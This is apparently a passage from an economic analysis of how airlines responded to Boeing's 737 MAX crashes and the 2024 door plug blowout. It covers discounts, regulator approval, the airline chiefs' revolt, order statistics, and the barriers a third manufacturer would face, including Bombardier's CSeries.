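The sales records fit the model. An airline whose purchases made up an extra tenth of an aircraft type's total production paid 6 to 10 percent less per aircraft, relative to the average price. The 6 percent estimate, which allows for lasting relationships between particular airlines and manufacturers, is less certain statistically. Onishi also cites Ellison and Snyder (2010), who found that large buyers got discounts only where sellers competed. If that is true of aircraft, Boeing's failure would deprive a large airline of both the competitive price and its quantity discount.

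By June 2019 Boeing had gone three months without a MAX order, so it also needed the publicity of an endorsement from the owner of British Airways. ATW guessed that Walsh had probably obtained "the deal of the century" on price.

No outsider can check that guess. IAG told its shareholders in 2022 that it was paying far less than Boeing's basic prices, which were about $120 million for the version of the MAX 8 it had chosen and $130 million for a MAX 10. But it called both Boeing's and Airbus's discounts "very substantial", and said that each manufacturer would refuse to sell if IAG published the prices it paid. Airlines get large discounts in ordinary times too, so showing that Boeing was compensating its customers for the MAX's reputation would require evidence that its discounts grew after the crashes.

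Ryanair's case also suggests that price mattered. According to industry sources cited by Creedy, Boeing's contract guaranteed that Ryanair would always pay less for the MAX than its competitors. O'Leary said that a lower price was "certainly part of the discussion" about further orders. He wanted a strong Boeing, but evidently saw no need for Ryanair to pay extra to support it.

Large customers probably chose to stay with Boeing more because it offered them good terms than because they wanted to preserve competition. Small airlines could expect smaller discounts and had less effect on Boeing's future, so the shortage of Airbus jets better explains why they stayed.

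### Trust in the regulators' approval

A discount would not have attracted an airline that expected the MAX to crash again. When Walsh signed the letter, he said he expected the aircraft to return to service "having received approval from the regulators". He was relying on them to decide whether the MAX was safe, and they had several years to do so before IAG's first delivery.

When the FAA cleared the MAX in November 2020, it required new software, wiring changes and more pilot training, and airlines had to prepare jets that had been in storage. European and British regulators later cleared the aircraft too. IAG told its shareholders that customers had received more than 800 MAX jets by June 2022, and that these had flown more than 1.5 million hours since 2020.

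Those flight hours alone were weak evidence of safety. A common statistical rule of thumb is that if something has not happened in *n* hours, its true rate could be as high as 3/*n* per hour (at 95 percent confidence). So 1.5 million hours without a fatal crash are consistent with a rate of one crash every 500,000 hours. Fifty jets that each flew 3,000 hours a year would fly 500,000 hours in a little over three years. Airlines needed better assurance, and they had to get it from the regulators' study of the repairs, which few airlines could have repeated themselves.

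Clearance from several regulators made the MAX easier to keep or buy, because it eased fears of another crash or grounding and gave airlines something to tell nervous passengers. IAG still warned its shareholders that the MAX's reputation might put some passengers off, and that the FAA's closer scrutiny could delay approval of the MAX 10.

One objection to this trust is that the FAA had also approved the MAX before the two crashes. Its second approval was presumably more convincing because it followed 20 months of work on a known fault, and because regulators elsewhere made their own decisions. Some were slower to agree, and China did not let the MAX fly again until 2023, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Boeing wins FAA approval to ramp up 737 Max production*. China's major airlines have ordered or committed to about 700 Airbus jets since July 2022. Boeing's drought of major Chinese orders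 began after 2017, before either crash, so the regulator's doubts about the MAX may not explain those purchases.

If airlines treat every approved aircraft as safe enough, a manufacturer loses no customers by being the less careful of two approved sellers. The pressure to do more than win approval must then come from regulators, or from the fear of an accident that regulators fail to prevent.

The door plug blowout was an accident of that kind. The repairs that cleared the MAX in 2020 mainly addressed its flight-control software. NPR reported that investigators found the Alaska Airlines jet had left Boeing's factory without four key bolts.

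### The airline chiefs' revolt of March 2024

The blowout led to the clearest case of what Hirschman called voice. Reuters described it that March in *How Boeing's leadership was 'fired' by its own customers*, relying largely on unnamed people familiar with the discussions. The heads of the large US airlines, at a meeting of their trade association, Airlines for America, spoke privately with Jennifer Homendy, who chaired the US accident investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board. After she left, several of them, including Scott Kirby of United, said it was time to go to Boeing's board.

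The chief executives of Southwest, United, Alaska and American then asked to meet the directors, without Boeing's chief executive, Dave Calhoun, to complain about the lack of progress. Boeing's chairman, Larry Kellner, who had once run an airline, offered separate meetings with the airlines instead. Johnsson (2024) reported on 21 March, in *Amid rising anger at Boeing, board members will hold customer meetings without CEO Dave Calhoun*, that Kellner and two or three other directors would attend each meeting, starting the following week. A Boeing official said that Calhoun supported the plan.

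On 25 March, Boeing (2024) announced that Calhoun would step down at the end of the year. Kellner would not stand for re-election, and Steve Mollenkopf would replace him as chair. Stephanie Pope took over the commercial aircraft business from Stan Deal, who was retiring.

The airlines had wanted Boeing to find and fix the problems in its factories. After the departures, they also called for a chief executive with a strong record in manufacturing. Calin Rovinescu, a former head of Air Canada, told Reuters that Boeing needed an engineer with the patience to get into the details of the factory floor. Boeing chose Kelly Ortberg, an engineer who had run the aircraft electronics maker Rockwell Collins.

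Some large customers did not join the dispute. Delta publicly stayed out of it, and Ryanair declined to meet Boeing's directors. Ryanair's O'Leary defended Calhoun but criticised Boeing's operations in Seattle. At a conference in Dublin that January, lessors had backed Calhoun in public, though delegates were critical in private.

Reuters' sources were certain that the airlines had caused the departures. One said that the US carriers "were determined to force regime change", and another described the managers as "fired by its customers". Calhoun said the decision was his own and that he had been considering it for some time. Anonymous sources may exaggerate their own side's influence, and others were also putting pressure on Boeing. The head of the FAA had said that an audit raised concerns about the company's safety culture, and the Justice Department had opened a criminal investigation.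 Richard Aboulafia, an industry analyst, told NPR that investors, regulators and Congress were dissatisfied too.

The departures came within days of the airlines' demand, which supports their claim. The airlines probably hastened the change, but it is much less clear whether Calhoun would have kept his job through the year without their pressure.

### Complaints from customers who could not leave

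Hirschman argued that complaints carry more weight when the customer could also leave. United could at least threaten to leave, and Kirby had flown to France to talk to Airbus. But Southwest's chief executive joined the revolt even though the airline flew only 737s and could not have replaced them for many years.

The airlines had other sources of influence, since they would be placing orders for decades and their public complaints could alarm investors and politicians. Acting together also helped, because the board could not dismiss the concerns of four of Boeing's biggest customers as those of a single airline. Jeffrey Sonnenfeld, a management professor at Yale, told Reuters it was "career-ending" for an executive if all of a company's customers lost confidence in him and went to his superiors.

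Voice also suited airlines that needed Boeing to survive. Cancelling orders would have weakened the company, while replacing its managers punished the people in charge and left Boeing able to build jets. Managers may also care more about keeping their jobs than about sales ten years later, so a customer revolt could deter them even if nobody cancels an order.

That deterrent may be unreliable. Airlines that stayed out of the revolt, such as Delta and Ryanair, would benefit from any improvement without having risked offending an important supplier. Voice therefore has the same problem as an order placed to preserve competition, because one airline bears the burden of securing a benefit that all of them share.

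The airlines seem to have been slow to use their influence over Boeing. When Boeing's commercial customers did revolt, Sonnenfeld could not think of an earlier case. The revolt followed an accident in which nobody was seriously injured, at a time when regulators were limiting Boeing's production and airlines were short of jets. Reuters reported that the industry's unity had broken down after the 2018 and 2019 crashes, as the groundings led to lawsuits over delays. Late deliveries may have angered the airlines as much as the danger did. If so, customers would be less likely to revolt over a risk that did not disrupt their business.

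### What changed in the factories

The best-documented changes came from the FAA. After the blowout, it limited MAX production to 38 jets a month, and Boeing has since needed the agency's approval for each increase. In May 2026, Boeing passed the FAA's final review for building 47 a month, according to AviationPros' *FAA Approves Boeing's Next Max Production Increase, CEO Ortberg Says*. Boeing had tested its systems at the higher rate before the review began, and the FAA said its inspectors had examined the production lines extensively. Boeing's CEO plans to raise production by five jets a month at a time, with about six months between increases.

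Boeing also dropped its hope of building 57 jets a month at Renton, its existing 737 plant near Seattle. Ortberg said it could not do so "with our current safety and quality processes". Boeing has instead set up another line in nearby Everett, so that the others can make up some of the lost work if one line has a problem. It had been preparing this line since 2023, so the line was not originally a response to the blowout. In November 2026 the line still had to pass an FAA audit before Boeing could deliver any aircraft from it, as Johnsson and Ostrower (2026) reported in *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle as its 737 North Line comes to life*.

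The airlines' contribution is harder to judge. They may have influenced who led Boeing, and therefore how willingly the company cooperated with the FAA. Ortberg says customers have praised Boeing's openness and the quality of its jets, but this is his own account, not a measure of defects. The FAA could limit Boeing to building 38 MAX jets a month, which no airline had the power to do.

In the month of the FAA's approval, an analyst asked Ortberg what he would say to investors who still worried about Boeing's past problems. Ortberg said the company had to deliver on its plans and pointed to its "huge backlog". He said a new customer who ordered a MAX would not receive it until the 2030s.

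## The view that Boeing was punished, tested against the order record

A "huge backlog" does not prove that customers forgave Boeing, because they could have given more of their new orders to Airbus, or demanded lower prices for the MAX, and still left Boeing with years of work. Some of the record looks like this kind of slow punishment. Boeing's net orders were negative in both 2019 and 2020, Airbus has delivered more jets every year since the grounding began, and Boeing seems to have sold the MAX cheaply once it could fly again. But the pandemic, the regulators and the merits of Airbus's jets could have produced similar figures.

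### Orders and deliveries since 2018

The table shows net orders for aircraft of all types, with gross orders in brackets for most years.

| | Airbus net (gross) orders | Airbus deliveries | Boeing net (gross) orders | Boeing deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 747 (831) | 800 | 893 | 806 |
| 2019 | 768 (1,131) | 863 | −87 (246) | 380 |
| 2020 | 268 (383) | 566 | −1,194 (184) | 157 |
| 2021 | 507 | 611 | 535 (909) | 340 |
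| 2026, January to October | 1,305 (1,376) | 621 | 851 (828) | 524 |

The Airbus figures up to 2020 come from Airbus' *2018 Results* (2019) and its next two annual releases (Airbus, 2020, 2021). Boeing's 2018 figures come from Boeing (2019), and its 2019 figures come from the Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Boeing reports slump in 2019 orders* (2020). Both companies' 2021 results come from FlightGlobal. The 2026 Airbus figures come from Ekonomist's *Airbus yıl sonu hedefine doğru* (2026), with gross orders for the first nine months from ATC News. The 2026 Boeing figures come from HeadTopics.

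Sources give different figures for Boeing's net orders in 2020. Boeing first announced minus 1,026, according to AirInsight (2021), and FlightGlobal reported minus 1,194 a year later. Only the later figure fits the backlog Boeing reported at the end of 2021, so Boeing probably revised its count of doubtful orders.

Boeing's net order total for 2019 was negative in large part because one customer, the Indian airline Jet Airways, went bankrupt. Boeing had 54 net orders before it removed those it considered doubtful, including a big one from Jet Airways. It lost about 190 orders to cancellations, while Airbus lost 363, partly because Airbus had decided to stop making the A380. Boeing's trouble that year was winning new orders. Its 246 gross orders were its fewest since 2003, and Airbus won more than four times as many.

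New orders recovered quickly. In 2021, the first full year after the FAA cleared the MAX, Boeing had more net orders than Airbus, even though customers cancelled 395 of its 737s. Boeing (2023) reported 774 net orders for 2022. For the MAX alone, net orders were 561 in 2022, 883 in 2023, 242 in 2024 and 577 in 2025. The low 2024 figure is consistent with customers punishing Boeing for the door plug blowout, but some fall was likely anyway after an unusually good year for single-aisle sales in 2023.

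The gap in deliveries has lasted longer. In 2025 Airbus delivered more jets than Boeing for the seventh year running, 793 to 600, according to CAPA's *Aircraft order backlog eases to 12 years as Airbus outsells Boeing again*. The lead has shrunk from 483 jets in 2019 to 97 in the first ten months of 2026, although provisional November figures in Khaleej Times would add 39. But deliveries mostly depend on how many jets a company can build and is legally allowed to hand over. Boeing's shortfall is poor evidence that customers rejected its jets, because most of the ones it failed to deliver had buyers waiting.

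Backlogs changed less. Aviation Today (2019) reported that Airbus had a backlog of 7,577 aircraft at the end of 2018, already 29 percent larger than Boeing's 5,873. By autumn 2026, Airbus's backlog was 33 percent larger counting all orders, or nearly 50 percent larger excluding the orders that Boeing doubts. Even this comparison overstates Boeing's position, because slow deliveries keep orders in the backlog longer.

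### Where the cancelled orders went

FlightGlobal (2021) counted 675 MAX cancellations between January 2020 and February 2021. Lessors made 429 of them, ten named airlines made 158, and unidentified customers made the other 88. Boeing also removed roughly 570 MAX jets from its backlog as accounting adjustments. The cancellations and adjustments together eliminated 28 percent of the 737 orders Boeing held at the start of 2020. New orders for 169 jets offset only a small part of the loss.

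The two groups overlap, because some accounting adjustments reflected customers who were trying to leave. In mid-2020 the struggling airline Norwegian told Boeing that it was terminating its orders for 92 MAX jets. Boeing moved an undisclosed number of them into the doubtful category instead of recording a cancellation.

These 14 months help test whether only Airbus's full order book had kept customers with Boeing. Many MAX buyers could cancel without penalty because their jets were so late. Airlines were also postponing Airbus jets, which should have opened some delivery slots. If many customers had been waiting for a chance to leave Boeing, they should have replaced a good share of the cancelled orders with Airbus orders.

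Few customers seem to have replaced their cancelled MAX jets with Airbus ones. FlightGlobal mentioned none that did, and the only swaps it described, by Air Lease and Oman Air, were for another Boeing model, the 787. Virgin Australia cancelled 48 MAX jets but ordered 25 in November 2020, according to AirInsight.

AirInsight put new orders for the A320neo family at 296 in 2020. Even if former MAX customers had placed all of them, they would have replaced fewer than half of the MAX jets they cancelled.

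A few of these customers later bought Airbus jets. Air Canada, which had cancelled 21 MAX jets, received two A321neos through a lessor in October 2026, according to CAPA's *Airbus reports 202 commercial aircraft orders and 74 deliveries for Oct-2026* (2026). The lessor Aviation Capital Group, which had cancelled 76, ordered 75 A320neo-family jets that month. After more than five years, it is hard to call either the delivery or the order a response to the crashes.

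The test is less decisive than it looks, because Airbus cut production in response to the pandemic. Its deliveries fell 34 percent in 2020, in line with a plan it made that April. Air Data News reported that in early 2022 Airbus was building 45 A320neo-family jets a month, down from about 60 before the pandemic, and that analysts estimated the wait for one at five to six years. The postponed deliveries therefore opened fewer slots than one might expect.

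A shortage of Airbus jets could still have kept some customers at Boeing, but the test is evidence against treating the 675 cancellations as defections. Most of these customers probably just wanted fewer new jets during the pandemic.

### Why Airbus lost so few orders in the same pandemic

Customers cancelled 115 Airbus jets in 2020, but only 22 were from the A320neo family, about 0.4 percent of the A320neos on order at the start of the year. The MAX cancellations, counted over a period two months longer, came to about 15 percent of Boeing's 737 backlog. If the two groups of customers had differed only in what they thought of the aircraft, this difference would be strong evidence that customers penalized Boeing for the crashes.

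But only buyers whose jets were very late had the right to cancel and recover their deposits. A customer whose A320neo was ready on time had good reason to ask for a later delivery date instead. Emirates and the Japanese airline ANA did this with their A380s.

The gap between 0.4 and 15 percent therefore reflects both distrust of the MAX and the chance to cancel without penalty, which many Airbus customers might also have liked to use. The totals cannot separate these causes. A fair comparison would need customers whose jets were equally late but whose model had never crashed.

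The cancelling customers' later orders are more informative. Avolon cancelled 94 MAX jets, more than any other customer that FlightGlobal named. In October 2026 it agreed to buy 140, along with 75 A320neos and 35 long-haul A330neos, according to Halpin, in *Lessor Avolon orders 250 Boeing, Airbus jets with option for 100 more*. These were its largest orders ever from either manufacturer. Avolon seems to have used its right to cancel to get through a slump, then returned when demand recovered.

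Avolon's choice also suggests that it expects airlines to want the MAX in the 2030s. As a lessor, it makes money only if airlines rent its jets, and it has no pilots of its own to retrain, so it would have little reason to buy 140 MAX jets that it expected airlines to avoid, even at a good price. But it also took options on another 100 Airbus jets, and nobody outside the deal knows how it would have split the order if both manufacturers had had plenty of delivery slots.

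### Airlines that threatened to leave

Garuda Indonesia protested most directly. Less than two weeks after the second crash, it asked Boeing to cancel 49 MAX jets because its passengers had lost trust in the aircraft, according to DW's *Indonesia's Garuda to scrap Boeing 737 MAX order* (2019). Garuda had ordered 50 in 2014 and received one.

Garuda may have had other reasons. The Star's *Airlines with buyers' remorse may use Boeing 737 MAX ban* reported that the airline had already cut its order from 49 jets to 20 before the crash, which conflicts with DW's figure. In the same article, Brendan Sobie, an analyst at CAPA, said the grounding gave airlines that might have ordered too many jets a chance to reconsider. Such an airline would find it easier to blame nervous passengers than to admit it had ordered too many jets.

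Lion Air had been questioning its 187 outstanding MAX orders since one of its jets crashed in October 2018. After the second crash, it said it would take no more MAX jets until investigators published their final report on its own crash. It was reportedly considering Airbus at the time. FlightGlobal did not name Lion Air or Garuda among the airlines that had cancelled by February 2021, though either could be one of the unidentified customers.

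The Saudi discount airline flyadeal did switch to Airbus. It had committed in December 2018 to buy 30 MAX jets, with an option on 20 more, but in July 2019 it chose the same number of A320neos instead. The Los Angeles Times called it the first airline to officially avoid the MAX since the grounding.

Little prevented the airline from switching to Airbus. It had not agreed final terms with Boeing, and it already flew only Airbus jets. Its parent, Saudi Arabian Airlines, had just placed an Airbus order that could supply it from 2021, while Airbus's other A320neos were sold out until 2024. Its chief executive, Con Korfiatis, had said in April that the airline was open to other options if the repairs took too long, so he was evidently worried about the delay as well as the crashes.

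This case fits the view that practical obstacles kept other airlines with Boeing. But an airline that had flown only Airbus jets and had not yet signed for the MAX may also have been less attached to Boeing to begin with.

### Whether the cost of a second fleet kept airlines at Boeing

An airline that flies only 737s might stay with Boeing even if Airbus had jets to spare, because buying from Airbus would mean losing the savings from flying a single type of aircraft. This is an alternative to the explanation that order books were full, since both predict that customers will stay.

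The sums suggest that waiting was the bigger obstacle for large airlines. Rob Morris, a consultant at Ascend Flightglobal, told DW that adding an unfamiliar type often costs as much as $100 million in training and technical changes. For an order of 50 jets, that is $2 million each, and for 200 jets it is half a million. Waiting five years for an Airbus costs $6 million to $11 million a jet, on the earlier estimate based on fuel. For an airline buying only ten jets, the second fleet would add $10 million each, about as much as the wait. (These figures leave out the lasting expense of keeping separate pilots and spare parts.)

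Airlines' existing fleets provide a rough test of why they stayed with Boeing. If airlines stayed because of the cost of adding a second aircraft type, those that already flew Airbus jets should have been the most willing to leave. If they stayed because of the shortage of delivery slots, already flying Airbus jets should have made little difference.

United is a good example of the shortage. It flew jets from both manufacturers, and its chief executive, Scott Kirby, was among Boeing's most outspoken critics after the blowout. It had ordered 277 MAX 10s that were at least five years late. In March 2024, *United is scrambling for Airbus jets* (Philip, Schlangenstein and Johnsson, 2024) reported that United was close to securing three dozen or more A321neos from lessors, for delivery between 2025 and 2027.

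That is about one A321neo for every eight MAX 10s on order. Kirby said he would buy only "where the economics work", and he told Boeing to build the smaller MAX 9 for United until regulators approved the MAX 10. United therefore planned to replace many of the missing MAX 10s with MAX 9s. The cost of adding Airbus to its fleet cannot explain this, since United already flew Airbus jets. Philip and colleagues took the small number of A321neos as a sign of how little capacity anyone could free up.

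Some all-Airbus airlines chose to add the MAX. The Vietnamese airline VietJet flew only A320s when it ordered 200 MAX jets. After the second crash, it said it would wait for the investigation before deciding whether to keep the order. It was still taking delivery of MAX jets in October 2026, according to CAPA's *Boeing reports 165 commercial aircraft orders and 46 deliveries for Oct-2026* (2026). VietJet could have avoided both the MAX and the cost of a second fleet by staying with Airbus.

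Allegiant, a discount airline based in Las Vegas, flew only older Airbus A319s and A320s when it announced an order for 50 MAX jets in January 2022, after the grounding. According to Air Data News, its treasurer, Robert Neal, said Boeing had offered very attractive prices and could start deliveries in 2023. Allegiant ordered six more in October 2026.

For Allegiant, then, a low price and early delivery outweighed the crashes and the cost of a second fleet. Among these cases, its order is the best evidence that Boeing was punished through lower prices. But Boeing had about 450 finished MAX jets when the grounding ended and had delivered only a small part of them by early 2022. Some had no buyer because customers had cancelled. Boeing would have discounted these unsold jets even if every airline had trusted them.

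How long the discount would last depends on the reason for it. A discount to clear parked jets should end when they are gone, while a discount for a damaged reputation could last as long as buyers remember the crashes. Allegiant's account fits the parked-jet explanation at least as well as the reputation one.

An airline can cancel orders without switching manufacturers. Gol, a Brazilian airline that flew only 737s, cancelled 34 MAX jets in March 2020, as the pandemic spread, but was still taking delivery of new ones in October 2026. The benefits of flying a single type of aircraft may well have kept it with Boeing for the jets it still wanted.

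These airlines made the news, so they are not a fair sample. But airlines with mixed fleets bought the MAX, as did all-Airbus airlines, which suggests that fleet commonality was not the main reason Boeing kept its large customers. Commonality may have mattered more to small airlines, whose decisions attract less attention.

### How much of Airbus's lead comes from the crashes

Airbus was ahead in single-aisle jets before either crash. Airbus (2018) claimed 54 percent of net single-aisle sales over the previous ten years. But in 2018 Boeing had 675 net orders for the 737, compared with 541 for the Airbus A320 family, so Boeing was not clearly in decline when the grounding began.

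Net orders for the two newest families show how the balance changed:

| | A320neo family | 737 MAX | Airbus's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch to end of 2018 | 6,390 | 5,049 | 56% |
| 2019 and 2020 | 926 | −665 | n/a |
| 2021 to autumn 2026 | 5,176 | 3,178 | 62% |

Airbus's share since 2021 is six points higher than before the grounding. If Boeing had kept its old share of 44 percent, it would have sold about 500 more MAX jets in that period, or roughly a year's production. That shortfall would put *s*, the share of customers who leave in the earlier condition for honest trade, at about 14 percent. Including 2019 and 2020 raises the shortfall to about 1,300 jets and *s* to about a third, but many of those orders disappeared because of the pandemic.

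At an interest rate of 5 percent, permanently losing that many customers would cost a company about three to seven years of honest profit, which would outweigh any smaller gain from cutting corners. That is a real deterrent, but far weaker than losing every customer, which would cost twenty years of profit. The estimate also favors the view that customers punished Boeing, because it attributes every lost order to the crashes.

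Because Boeing has a long backlog of 737 orders, most of that loss will not reduce its profits until the 2030s. At 5 percent interest, losing a profit ten years from now costs 61 percent as much as losing the same profit today.

Much of Airbus's gain came from the A321neo, the longest jet in the A320neo family. It made up 35 percent of the family's net orders up to the end of 2018 and about 94 percent from then on. Some of this increase came from customers switching existing A320neo orders to the larger jet. Still, the A320neo itself, the closest rival to the MAX 8 (the version that crashed), has gained fewer than 350 net orders since the start of 2019. If airlines had simply been abandoning the MAX 8, the A320neo should have won more new orders.

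Airlines had good reasons besides the crashes to want the A321neo. Air Data News wrote that the MAX 9 and MAX 10 had little to offer against it, particularly its long-range versions, which can fly up to 4,700 nautical miles. The MAX 10 can fly up to 3,100, according to American Machinist's *Boeing Draws Record Order for 737 MAX-10*. Airbus attributed part of its strong 2019 sales to demand for the longest-range version, the A321XLR, which would probably have sold well even if no MAX had crashed.

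Boeing's safety problems did help the A321neo indirectly. Boeing had wanted the MAX 10 to enter service in 2020, but the FAA did not certify it until October 2026. Philip and colleagues reported that regulators were examining new Boeing aircraft more carefully. Meanwhile, airlines that wanted a large single-aisle jet on a dependable date had a strong reason to choose Airbus, whatever they thought of Boeing's safety.

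Lessors ordered 230 MAX 10s in 2026, including Avolon's 140. These orders suggest that Airbus had an advantage partly because Boeing had no certified rival to the A321neo, and that this part of the advantage may now shrink. Any advantage that remains would be a better measure of how far airlines have turned away from Boeing.

### Penalties from regulators and from customers

Boeing's largest drop in deliveries came after regulators grounded the 737 MAX. Boeing had raised 737 production to 52 jets a month in mid-2018. At that rate, it would have built about 1,040 jets during the 20-month grounding, twice the 500 orders it has lost since 2021 through its lower market share. It delivered only 27 MAX jets in 2020, all in December, after the FAA had cleared the aircraft.

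The comparison is imperfect because a grounding mostly delays sales, whereas Boeing loses the sale when a customer moves to Airbus. But the delay was expensive too. In March 2019 Morris estimated that each full month without deliveries would cost Boeing and its suppliers about $2.5 billion in cash flow. Boeing (2021) reported free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and investment, of minus $4.3 billion in 2019 and minus $19.7 billion in 2020. The pandemic accounts for part of the 2020 figure.

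The cost of the FAA's production cap of 38 MAX jets a month is harder to estimate. The cap does not seem to have held Boeing back at first, since MAX deliveries fell from 387 in 2023 to 260 in 2024, or about 22 a month. In 2025 Boeing delivered 440, or about 37 a month, so the cap was probably restricting it by then.

If Boeing could otherwise have met its goal of 50 jets a month, the cap reduced its output by up to 12 a month until the FAA raised it in October 2025. That estimate is probably too high, given Boeing's later shortage of wings. HeadTopics reported that Boeing did not expect to reach 52 a month, its rate before the grounding, until the second half of 2027. A cap also hurts airlines, because they have to wait longer for jets they have ordered.

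## Whether a third manufacturer could have taken Boeing's customers

At the start of 2018, Western airlines could still buy new jets with more than 100 seats from manufacturers other than Airbus and Boeing. Canada's Bombardier had recently brought out the CSeries, and Brazil's Embraer made regional jets with up to about 120 seats. By the time the Lion Air jet crashed that October, Airbus had taken control of the CSeries, and Boeing had agreed to buy most of Embraer's airliner business. China's state-owned COMAC was still testing its first rival to the 737.

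An airline that stopped trusting Boeing in 2019 and could not get delivery slots at Airbus had no other independent manufacturer to buy from. The timing was partly bad luck, but the cost of building airliners makes it hard for a third company to survive.

### Why the first few hundred jets lose money

A learning curve describes how quickly aircraft become cheaper to build as a factory gains experience. In its usual form, if the first jet costs *c* to build,

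cost of the *n*th jet = *c* × *n*^(−*b*)

Each doubling of total output cuts the cost of a jet by the same percentage, which the exponent *b* determines. Suppose the first jet costs $200 million to build and each doubling saves 20 percent, which makes *b* about 0.32. The second jet then costs $160 million, the fourth $128 million and the 128th about $42 million.

If airlines will pay $40 million per jet, the company loses money on each of its first 148 jets, for a total of about $2.6 billion. Profits on later jets don't cover those losses until about the 480th. If the company also spent $5.4 billion on development, as Bombardier did, it breaks even at about the 840th jet. At 60 jets a year, that takes 14 years, not counting interest. An established rival that has already built a thousand jets can charge the same $40 million and make a profit on every one.

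*A Dynamic Analysis of the Market for Wide-Bodied Commercial Aircraft* (Benkard, 2004) describes a real case that went worse than this. The American company Lockheed built the L-1011, a jet with two aisles, from 1972 to 1985. The first ten cost an average of about $220 million each to build. Costs then fell steeply, but for essentially all 14 years the jet's price was below its average production cost. Lockheed lost about $2.5 billion on production and spent another $2.5 billion on development.

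Benkard built a model in which manufacturers decide each year whether to enter the market, whether to leave it and how many jets to build. The model came close to reproducing Lockheed's prices and its eventual exit. It made sense for Lockheed to keep selling at a loss for so long, because it always had a reasonable chance of future success and each jet made the next one cheaper to build. On this account, Lockheed lost $5 billion while acting rationally, which would worry anyone thinking of financing a new manufacturer.

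Airlines might not gain from having more manufacturers, either. In the worked example, a company with half the experience has unit costs 25 percent higher. If three companies shared the orders of two, each would learn more slowly. Benkard simulated a legal limit on any one company's market share and found that it would very probably do more harm than good, and that buyers would suffer most.

### Approval, engines and spare parts

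A new design also takes a long time to reach airlines. Bombardier conceived the CSeries in 2004 and launched it in 2008, but the FAA did not certify it until 2016. Boeing could avoid much of the expense of a new design by updating an aircraft it already had. The US International Trade Commission's *100- to 150-Seat Large Civil Aircraft from Canada* (2018) found that the MAX 7, the smallest MAX, cost Boeing much less to develop than an all-new aircraft would have.

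A new manufacturer has to buy its engines from the same few companies as Airbus and Boeing. Pratt & Whitney, whose late deliveries held back the A320neo, also makes the engines for the CSeries and for Embraer's newest jets, the E2s. COMAC's C919 uses engines from CFM, which also supplies the MAX. A new manufacturer therefore does little to relieve an engine shortage, and may just compete with Airbus and Boeing for engines.

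Airlines keep jets for decades, need parts, repairs and trained mechanics wherever they fly, and want to be able to resell the jets later. A popular model is a less risky purchase because its maker is less likely to abandon it and more airlines will want it second-hand. Boeing called this advantage "commercial momentum". The US International Trade Commission asked 11 buyers whether it had affected their purchases of jets with 100 to 150 seats, and six said it had. Four of those six were lessors, which have to lease the same aircraft to one airline after another.

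Airbus got past these obstacles with government money. Irwin and Pavcnik (2001) note in *Airbus versus Boeing Revisited* that European governments gave it substantial financial help when it began production in the early 1970s. It introduced its first wide-body jet in 1974 but had no single-aisle jet to compete with the 737 until 1988. When the United States and Europe agreed to limit aircraft subsidies in 1992, prices rose by about 3.7 percent, which suggests that airlines had been getting some of the benefit. Airbus's history suggests that a third manufacturer would need a government prepared to lose money for many years, and few countries have both the industry and the budget for that.

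### Bombardier's expensive jet

Canada, Quebec and Britain helped pay for the CSeries. Bombardier had expected to spend $2.1 billion developing it, but the cost came to $5.4 billion and reportedly brought the company close to bankruptcy in 2015.

Bombardier's CSeries burned less fuel per seat than Boeing's smallest 737s, and most of the buyers who answered the USITC's questions rated it better on running costs. Bombardier also had room in its production schedule, which Boeing lacked. In September 2017, Boeing had a backlog of 4,431 jets from the 737 family, or seven to eight years of work. Bombardier had 360 CSeries orders and expected to have spare capacity until at least 2022. But supplier problems had already made it miss its production targets, so its actual spare capacity may have been smaller.

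Bombardier needed a famous customer. In April 2016 Delta ordered 75 of the CS100, the smaller of the two versions, and took options on 50 more. Market estimates put the price at around $23 million per jet. Bombardier booked a $516 million loss that quarter on contracts, including Delta's, that it expected to cost more than they would bring in.

A new manufacturer sells its first jets cheaply to attract customers and gain experience, which lowers the cost of building later ones. Boeing did the same with the 787, which it discounted heavily in the years after its 2004 launch and later sold for much more. But Boeing had income from other aircraft in the meantime, whereas Bombardier was already short of cash.

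### Boeing's trade complaint

Boeing complained to the US government in April 2017 that Bombardier was selling subsidized jets at unfairly low prices. That December, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *100- to 150-Seat Large Civil Aircraft From Canada* (2017) upheld the subsidy claim, and a second department ruling the same day found that Bombardier was selling the jets below fair value. The subsidy duty alone was 212.39 percent. Bombardier said the two duties together would total about 300 percent, so a $23 million jet would have cost Delta more than $90 million.

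The duties could take effect only if the USITC also found that the imports harmed Boeing or threatened to. The USITC announced in January 2018 that all four commissioners had found the imports did neither, so no duties applied.

The commissioners concluded that Boeing had not lost the Delta sale to Bombardier's CSeries, because Boeing had no suitable new aircraft to sell. Delta wanted jets with 100 to 110 seats, and the smallest 737 on sale had 126 in a standard layout. Delta therefore considered the CS100, a new Embraer and two used models, but no new Boeing. Boeing offered Delta used Embraer jets instead, and Delta bought 19 of them and later resold them. The commissioners also found too little evidence that Bombardier would soon win other American orders at Boeing's expense.

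The larger CS300 was a closer rival. It had 130 seats to the MAX 7's 138, and both sides agreed that airlines could use the two on the same routes. But airlines were moving to bigger jets. According to an industry forecast quoted by the USITC, aircraft with 100 to 150 seats would fall from 23 percent of the single-aisle passenger fleet to 11 percent by 2027. In the month of the ruling, Southwest, the MAX 7's first customer, postponed some of its MAX 7s and ordered 40 of the larger MAX 8 instead. The CSeries was therefore competing with the part of the 737 family that Boeing needed least.

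### How the CSeries became an Airbus

Meanwhile, in October 2017, Bombardier and Airbus had signed an agreement that would give Airbus 50.01 percent of the CSeries partnership. Airbus would get a modern small jet for the bottom of its range, and the CSeries would get access to Airbus's suppliers at lower cost. They also planned to assemble jets for American customers in Mobile, Alabama, where the import duties might not apply.

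Boeing's complaint probably helped push the CSeries to Airbus, Boeing's main competitor, but it was not the only cause. Bombardier said its talks with Airbus had begun in 2015, two years before the complaint and the same year Bombardier nearly went bankrupt.

Airbus took control on 1 July 2018 and renamed the jet the A220 the same month, less than four months before the Lion Air crash. Airbus's control made the jet a less risky purchase, since few airlines doubted that Airbus would still be supplying parts in 2040. But an airline that left Boeing for the A220 now made Airbus stronger, which was a drawback for any airline that wanted to keep two strong suppliers.

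Airbus has not made the A220 a great success. In late 2025, Hamilton reported in *Airbus and Boeing Still Struggling to Meet Narrowbody Airliner Demand* that airlines had ordered 941 of the jets and received 451, and that the programme was still losing money. Nearly 80 of the delivered jets were out of service, partly because of problems with their Pratt & Whitney engines, and owners had broken up a few for parts. Airbus was building six to eight a month and needed to build 14 to make a profit, but new orders had stalled.

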